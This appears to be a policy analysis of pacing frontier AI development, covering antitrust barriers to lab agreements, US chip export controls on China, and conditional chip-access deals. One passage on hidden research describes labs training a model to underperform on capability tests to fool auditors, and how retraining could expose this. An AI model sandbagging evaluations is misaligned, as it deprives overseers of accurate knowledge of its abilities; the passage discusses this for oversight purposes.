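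The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin around when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would be good now, but all of them support trying something moderate immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

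Labs could set a common limit themselves, but their agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like a promise to sell less. Safety may not be a defence. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so courts can't excuse an agreement on the ground that competition is harmful.

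Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

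Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked documents and instead treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

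The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a deal, since the public statements cited in Huamani don't commit anyone to a particular speed. But they want triple damages for paying subscribers across the country, which could be a huge sum. A cautious company lawyer might tell executives to stop discussing the subject with rivals, whatever the merits of the case.

The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. A legal limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

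Most antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, opposed a special exemption but welcomed official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. Officials can also withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

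Antitrust guidance is probably enough for labs that want to share test methods or accident reports. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves these labs more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. Guidance is less useful for an agreed speed limit, because a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so subscribers could still sue.

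An exemption would give labs more protection, but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse". A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

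Labs could also act separately, each announcing its own risk limit and letting the same assessors check it, hoping that others would follow. The AI Futures Project thinks this could lead to gradual restraint if all the labs trusted the assessors, but one lab's defection could restart the race.

### Whether foreign rivals would catch up

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs copy American algorithms and train their models on the answers of American ones. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

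Pacing by the United States alone could therefore gain about a year at most, the low end of what Amodei hopes for. Gaining much more time would probably require an agreement between countries.

Racing may not protect the American lead over China. American labs can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so China might steal a very capable model soon after a lab builds it. If labs improved their security while they slowed down, the United States could even end up further ahead. This is a good argument for better security, but it supports slowing down only if labs use the time to strengthen their security.

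The group would set the risk cap at the level the United States could achieve alone. The government could tighten the cap if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This deals with the fear of losing to China, but it would raise the permitted risk in a close race, when labs are already most tempted to cut corners, even if nobody had made AI any safer.

### Stored-up compute and hidden research

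Labs would probably keep buying chips while a speed limit was in force. Suppose a lab could use only 5% of its compute for capability research, and the government then dropped the rule. If the lab raised the share to 50%, it would have ten times as much research compute almost overnight. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the lab's research would go about three times as fast. This sudden acceleration could be more dangerous than the steady progress the rule had prevented.

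The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and leave far more compute in reserve. A domestic limit might last only a year or so. The government could also raise the research share a few percentage points at a time. Under a risk cap, assessors would treat a sudden jump in research compute as a danger in itself. None of this would help if a court struck down the rule or a new president abolished it in a day.

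Labs might also hide research from the auditors. They could train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability, or record experiments as work for customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors working inside the companies, combined with whistleblower protections, could catch most serious cheating in the United States. Auditors could retrain a model on research tasks to check whether its test scores had understated its ability. AI systems could do some of the auditing, and a company might trust them with its secrets because the company could wipe their memories afterwards.

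A few researchers with a new idea and a small cluster are much harder to spot than a large training run, and their idea might later save a lot of compute. The rule would also need to count compute a company uses abroad, or labs could move their research there.

Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection holds for Anthropic's current arrangement, which is voluntary. Evaluators inside a lab can discover that it is going too fast, but they can't make it slow down without legal backing.

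## Export controls on a rival country

The time American labs have for caution depends partly on how far behind Chinese labs are. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep them behind by restricting the chips they can buy and the machines they could use to make their own. These export controls depend on who the buyer is, not how it behaves, so they can reduce the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, by giving the leading labs more time, and only if those labs use it well.

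### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences that companies need to ship covered items to China. BIS refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial" unless there is an unusual reason to approve them, while applicants have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

The first rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. Later rules added the fast memory that AI chips need and imposed obligations on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The controls also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly all advanced AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan make some of the most important chipmaking machines. Washington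 offers them exemptions in return for adopting similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

The main rule on sales to China dates from 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and qualifies. Its newer Blackwell chips don't. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

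- American customers won't wait longer for their orders because of the sale;
- total shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half the number shipped to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its users and keep out unauthorised remote ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment.

None of these conditions concerns how carefully the buyer develops AI.

BIS still requires a licence to export advanced computing items to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and it reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023. But a Chinese lab could rent chips in a foreign data centre instead of buying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a "path of least resistance"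 around the controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute. That is about 760 H200s, a seventh of the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

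BIS may not have clear authority over cloud services, which is probably why the rule controls the chips' destination instead. The House passed a bill in January to give BIS that authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

### Four years of reversals

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
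| October 2023 | New limits end sales of the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking, and 140 more companies on a restricted list |
| April to July 2025 | US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees to allow them again |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales; Congress omits the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill |
| January 2026 | BIS ends the presumption of denial for the H200 |
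| August 2026 | China lets in its first H200s under its own import licences |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule takes effect; Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to put the AI Overwatch Act in the defence bill |

The early rules set technical limits, and Nvidia designed chips to fall just inside them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the first rule put too much weight on how fast chips can exchange data, which manufacturers could easily adjust. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H200's total processing performance (TPP). The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such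 chips in China.

The government's share rose to 25% for the H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect the money as a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route. The charge made the chips more expensive, but it didn't limit the number of chips Chinese companies could buy, and it gave the government a financial reason to approve sales.

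Officials approved far more chips for China than Nvidia shipped. The investment blogger Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, puts the approvals at 579,868 chips and says the Pentagon had flagged two of the buyers for military ties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Yet he had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

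Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 14% of the number approved. The US government's 25% share of the sales would be about $600 million.

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act was originally meant to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Nvidia lobbied against it last year with White House support, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. BIS's condition about American customers' orders is similar, but a later administration could drop it without Congress's approval.

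Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of this year's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The final defence bill hasn't passed yet, so the act isn't law.

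The same package includes two related bills. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking machines within 150 days, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

### How long a control takes to affect models

Banning sales of a chip doesn't affect the chips already in use. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to satisfy the 2022 export rule, and the October 2023 rule banned its sale there. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, a model trained on H800s. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A modest stockpile of about 2,000 chips could supply that in just over eight weeks.

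An export ban has a larger effect over time because labs everywhere keep buying more chips. Suppose a rival's compute would normally double every year and a ban stops all new purchases. After one year the rival has half the compute it would have had, and after three years it has an eighth.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, a rival with half the compute would be about 4 to 7 months behind, and one with an eighth would be 11 to 22 months behind. Real controls act more slowly, because some chips still get through and a lab needs months to turn new chips into a trained model.

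Restrictions on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect, because a Chinese factory can keep using its existing machines for years as long as someone services them. This is why the dispute over servicing in the MATCH Act matters.

### Estimates of the effect on compute

China's share of the world's AI compute is uncertain because companies rarely disclose what they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) counted known computing clusters and found that about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China, but its data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total. Chinese companies also have good reason to keep clusters of smuggled chips out of such a count.

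Another approach is to estimate production. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newsletter Faster, Please! in August 2026 that the American system makes about 20 times as much compute as China's. Fedasiuk expects the ratio to be about 8 to 1 by 2028, with China able to meet a third of its own demand. At those ratios, China's share of production would rise from about 5% to 11% if nobody else made compute. Estimates vary greatly depending on whether researchers count chips or measure their power use or performance.

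*Astral Codex Ten* reports the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The table converts these projections and Fedasiuk's ratios into months using the same rule of thumb. The conversion is rough because new supply is not the same as total compute.

| Estimate or scenario | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
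| Added in 2026, no smuggling | 31 | 18 to 36 months |
| Added in 2026, smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 12 to 24 months |
| Added in 2026, US allows large sales of better chips | About 2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Fedasiuk, production in 2026 | 20 | 16 to 31 months |
| Fedasiuk, production in 2028 | 8 | 11 to 22 months |

The first two rows imply that smuggled chips would provide about two thirds of China's new compute. This seems high, but nobody has a reliable count. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is so wide that it is hard to tell whether enforcement is mostly working or mostly failing.

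Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are smuggled into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people were smuggling in computers that contained them (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Smugglers typically use intermediaries in South-East Asia. *Astral Codex Ten* puts BIS's budget for policing chips at about $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,700 H200s.

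Estimates of Chinese production also vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, and its chips are weaker than Nvidia's best.

But weaker chips can still be useful in large numbers. CSIS argues that when the US designed the original controls, it underestimated how far China could get by using many slower chips, even though this is less efficient. A single licensing decision can also matter more than a year of Chinese industrial policy. On Kessler's figure, the H200s that BIS approved would amount to nearly three years of Huawei's output at its 2025 rate.

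### Why the gap in models is weak evidence

By mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to the assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is similar. There would probably be a gap even without the export controls. In 2024 private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. American labs also had an early start and can hire from much of the world.

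A small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese labs might have caught up or moved ahead without them. Applied to the compute estimates, the rule of thumb predicts an American lead of a year or more, which is larger than the actual gap. Either compute matters less than the rule assumes, or Chinese labs make up for the shortage by copying American ones. Comparisons of public models also leave out any models that American labs have built but not released.

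Better evidence would show what Chinese labs do differently because they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money, which is useful evidence but comes from only one company. The shortage might also have effects that a ranking of the best models doesn't measure. A lab with few chips can still train one excellent model, but it may have to run fewer experiments and turn away customers. The shortage could matter more as labs use large numbers of AI agents for research, because every agent needs compute.

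### Whether to sell chips to China

Supporters of denial want to widen the gap, or at least keep it from closing. They argue that American labs can't spend time on safety if a Chinese lab is about to overtake them. *Astral Codex Ten* adds that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one an American company can't use. The scarcity argument is less persuasive if BIS enforces the January rule's condition on American supply, but exporters certify their own compliance and officials were in a hurry to approve sales.

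Nvidia and its allies want to sell chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Developers who learn to program Nvidia chips tend to stay with them, and if Chinese labs relied on American hardware, Washington could threaten to cut them off later. Revenue from Chinese sales would also fund Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's.

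China's behaviour in 2026 is strong evidence against the dependence argument. When the United States allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government rationed the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 under their American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. Chinese companies evidently wanted American chips, but their government wouldn't let them become dependent on a supplier that had cut them off before.

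Others argue that controls backfire by speeding up China's chip industry. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS calls this the most dramatic demonstration that China could get round American limits. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China rushed to replace American technology.

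The argument that export controls backfire is partly right. A ban gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their money helps Huawei improve its chips. But China was already trying to make its own chips, and had set up a large state fund to do so in 2014, eight years before the first rule. *Astral Codex Ten* points out that a government determined to be self-sufficient can keep pursuing that goal even when cheaper imports are available. The controls probably sped up work that China would have done anyway, though nobody knows by how much.

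The choice therefore depends heavily on when AI becomes dangerous. Fedasiuk expects the United States and its partners to have a monopoly on high-end compute for at least three more years, and China to produce it in volume within five or six. If the most dangerous period comes before 2030, denying China this compute could help during that period, and the long-term drawbacks would matter less. If it comes in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up sales and influence for a lead it no longer has.

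Changing the policy every few months is harder to defend on any of these views. Each reversal gives Chinese companies another reason not to rely on American chips, and each reopening lets them stockpile before the next ban.

### China's view and its countermeasures

Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*). China's complaint has some merit as a matter of trade policy, since the rules restrict what factories in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia can do for Chinese customers, but China also uses trade controls to pressure other countries.

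China's strongest countermeasure is restricting mineral exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some chips. Within days of the December 2024 US rules, China restricted exports of critical minerals to US military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

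In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, and each side then suspended some of its measures for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, as described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). This suggests that China can sometimes make the United States give up a control, so estimates of how much a new control will slow China should allow for the chance that it won't last.

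When China responds by limiting purchases of American chips, it hurts its own labs in the short run, much as American controls do, but it guarantees sales for Huawei and reduces the harm a future American ban could do. It also deprives the United States of leverage, because a threat to stop sales means little to a government that is already restricting purchases.

### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

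The safety case for export controls assumes that a country with a longer lead will use some of it for caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that can see it is far ahead takes full precautions. But American labs also compete with one another. If three of them are within weeks of each other, any of them could lose its place by waiting three months, however far behind China is.

A national lead helps only if something makes the American labs slow down together, such as a law imposing the AI Futures Project's risk cap. Without such a rule, export controls may just prolong the race among American companies.

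American behaviour so far gives little reason to expect restraint unless a rule requires it. The United States has been ahead for as long as the controls have existed, yet leading labs have weakened their pledges to pause in that time. The Trump administration has treated the lead as a reason to stay ahead rather than a chance to slow down. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb, yet the project continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news. However, this was during wartime, and the Allies also had to defeat Japan.

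A lead still makes it easier to argue for caution. A senator who wants three months of testing can defend the delay more easily if the country is eight months ahead than if it is one month ahead.

Being behind may also make China less careful. In the same model, teams that fall behind take less care over safety, and Chinese labs already score poorly on the *AI Safety Index*. Denying China chips might still lower the total risk, because a careless lab with little compute takes longer to build something dangerous. But if Chinese labs cut safety research first when chips are short, some of that benefit is lost.

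### What domestic safety rules cost the lead

Opponents of safety laws often say that the laws would let China win the AI race. *Astral Codex Ten* estimates how much laws like California's SB 53 would cost AI labs. Two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities had estimated budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, so the post assumes a large lab would spend $25 million on similar work. That is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which was expected to be $25 billion or more. People at the labs thought the true cost of complying, including staff time and delay, would be closer to 1%, and the post adds another 1% for stricter rules later.

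An American lab that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could then train one about 9.8 times the size. By the rule of thumb, that shortens the lead by three to six days. Even a 10% reduction in size would shorten it by only two to four weeks. Having twice China's new compute instead of ten times as much, as in the scenario with large chip sales, would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

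The post argues that someone who opposes SB 53 because of China but supports selling China better chips has their priorities badly wrong, and it names David Sacks as an example. It also argues that some safety rules would protect the US lead over China, since stronger security keeps out spies and tracking the location of chips would help catch smugglers.

The estimate is persuasive for rules that mostly require tests and reports, but not for rules that limit speed. Whatever it costs in money, a three-month wait before release shortens the public lead by three months, which is a large part of a gap of three to eight months. Letting the lab use the model internally while it waits reduces both the loss in the research race and the gain in safety.

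### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this way of counting leads is part of the problem. They argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American leaders who proclaim a race may provoke one, which the United States could then lose. A race could also lead to war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side might think the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And both sides could lose control of the AI they build if they cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put AI safety first, both alone and with other countries.

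*Astral Codex Ten* accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument but agrees about China's present aims. It describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China tolerates being a year or two behind in models and tries to win by using AI in factories, drones and public services. If that is right, the rival that American labs fear isn't trying very hard to reach the same goal, though it could start. The post considers the argument that too large a gap would push chipmaking from roughly fifth among China's priorities to first, but dismisses it as too clever. That seems too quick, since Beijing's response to the H200 shows that it does adjust its plans to American policy.

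New AI capabilities, as well as talk, could set off a race. Fedasiuk thinks Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed China's security officials, who wanted to know when China could have its own. That alarm came from what the model could do, so softer speeches wouldn't have prevented it. American officials would lose almost nothing if they stopped talking about winning, and it would probably help a little. But Beijing would still have to decide whether the chip controls were meant to gain time for safety or to keep China permanently weaker, and American officials have given it plenty of reasons to believe the second.

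## Access to chips and models in return for safeguards

The United States denies China its best chips, but it can offer them to other countries on conditions. A country that wants chips, models or investment might have to guard its data centres, admit inspectors, keep Chinese companies off its computers or test dangerous models before release. Unlike the controls on China, the offer rewards conduct if any country can qualify by accepting the terms. So far, nearly all the conditions have been about security against theft and smuggling, and very few about whether the models are safe.

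### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the most ambitious scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. It extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
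- Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could each import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

A government in the middle tier could double its chip allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company there could apply for approved status and buy up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027, if it met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Cloud companies from the top tier could get general approval, but could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. The framework also controlled exports of some model weights.

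A country's tier depended mostly on its relationship with Washington. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. One of them, Poland, could not have joined Germany in the top tier by guarding its data centres better. The route for companies, however, rewarded conduct, and a single approved company could buy six times its country's basic allowance.

Morrison Foerster recounts that industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework in November 2026, so nobody knows whether countries would have accepted its terms or gone elsewhere.

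### What replaced it

No single scheme has replaced the framework. The American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program, mainly promotes sales. Companies form consortia that offer a full package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, and American diplomats show foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that chosen packages get faster export reviews, help from American officials with foreign governments, and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for companies that want to sell only part of a package, opened for applications on 30 November.

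Stan describes no safety duties for buyers. Any conditions would come mostly from the export licences, which the programme speeds up. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reported three times as many applications from sellers as officials had expected, and worries that the government had too few staff to handle them. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a government speeds up such a deal without asking for anything in return, it gives up its bargaining power.

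Bilateral deals require more in return. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access. Operators must check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement doesn't mention testing models for danger or limiting what Qatar may train. Under the Diffusion Framework, Qatar's basic allowance would have been a sixth as many chips, and they would have been older.

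The November rule, best known for restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips, also contains a threat to countries that don't cooperate. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict its exports to the United States or tighten its access to chips. Malaysia could therefore face these restrictions if it polices its data centres badly, but the rule contains no criteria for getting off the list.

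The State Department's Pax Silica initiative brings together countries that supply minerals, chipmaking equipment, chips and capital. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a programme launched in August to speed up trade among them. The initiative aims to secure supplies, and a country can contribute without changing how its labs develop AI.

### Two proposals for a coalition

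Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed a stricter exchange in *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 article for Lawfare named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and stop non-members from undercutting them, for example through export controls on chips. The United States would have to regulate its own developers too. Under the actual US deals, Qatar accepts American monitoring, but the American labs that build the most capable models face no equivalent federal duty.

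Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a looser coalition of democracies. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, for instance, and Japan could contribute chipmaking equipment. In return, members might get better access to chips and quicker approval for investments in one another's countries. They could also recognise one another's safety tests, report AI incidents in a common format and research safety together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest reviving the Diffusion Framework's preferential access, but negotiating it with allies instead of imposing it.

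The Carnegie paper leaves most of the members' duties undecided, and it selects members by their form of government more than by how carefully they develop AI. It argues that democracies with a clear lead would feel less pressure to cut corners. But, as with export controls, American labs would still be racing one another.

| Arrangement | What a recipient gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
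| Diffusion Framework, middle tier (rescinded) | About 50,000 H100 equivalents per country; up to 320,000 for an approved company | Approved companies meet American security standards |
| AI Exports Program | A package of American AI, with help on financing and licences | Meet the terms of any export licence |
| Qatar deal | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Secure the chips, check customers and accept monitoring |
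| *Chips for Peace* (proposed) | A share in the benefits of safe AI | Regulate frontier developers and help restrict non-members |
| Compute coalition (proposed) | Faster investment approvals and preferential access to chips | Contribute resources and keep shared standards, still to be agreed |

### When joining a club pays

In a 2015 paper on "climate clubs", the economist William Nordhaus explained how such a coalition could hold together. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cost to them. Nordhaus proposed that members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, voluntary coalitions achieved very little without a penalty, but a tariff of a few per cent could sustain a large coalition at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, keeping countries in was much harder.

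AI safeguards have the same problem. Suppose they cost a country $300 million a year and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but only $20 million of that harm would have fallen on the country itself. It won't adopt them for their own sake. A club can change this by offering members something outsiders can't have. The country will join if

value of the club's chips − cost of safeguards > value of the best alternative − penalty for staying out.

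The table shows some cases, leaving out the $20 million. The club's chips are worth $1 billion a year to the country after it has paid for them.

| Situation | Joining ($m) | Staying out ($m) | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's chips are worth $500m | 700 | 500 | Yes |
| The other supplier improves, to $800m | 700 | 800 | No |
| Same, but members impose $200m of tariffs on outsiders | 700 | 600 | Yes |
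| Chips worth $500m elsewhere, but safeguards cost $600m | 400 | 500 | No |
| Members sell to outsiders without conditions | 700 | 1,000 | No |

The last row is the most relevant to current policy. A promotion programme and a conditional access scheme work against each other if the same country can use either. The fourth row may explain why existing deals require locks and customer checks, which are a small burden, but don't require governments to limit the models they train.

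### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that already have the technology agree to help them develop it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

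That is a good result, but civilian help may have contributed little to it. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan gave them less reason to want a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. This may be partly because governments already interested in a bomb sought more assistance, but the training and equipment also made a bomb easier to build.

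This kind of exchange failed most clearly with India. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water on the promise of peaceful use, but India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. India had never joined the treaty, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their rule that buyers must accept full inspections. Among treaty members, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

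### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators. Members stopped importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to cover their added costs. Every country eventually joined, and members have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

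The Montreal Protocol's trade measures probably helped, since a country outside the treaty risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. It is hard to say how much, because members rarely had to use them and the treaty's fund was attractive too. Chemical companies also found affordable substitutes for CFCs, so countries could phase them out and still have refrigerators.

Monitoring of the ban on CFCs worked unusually well. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell.

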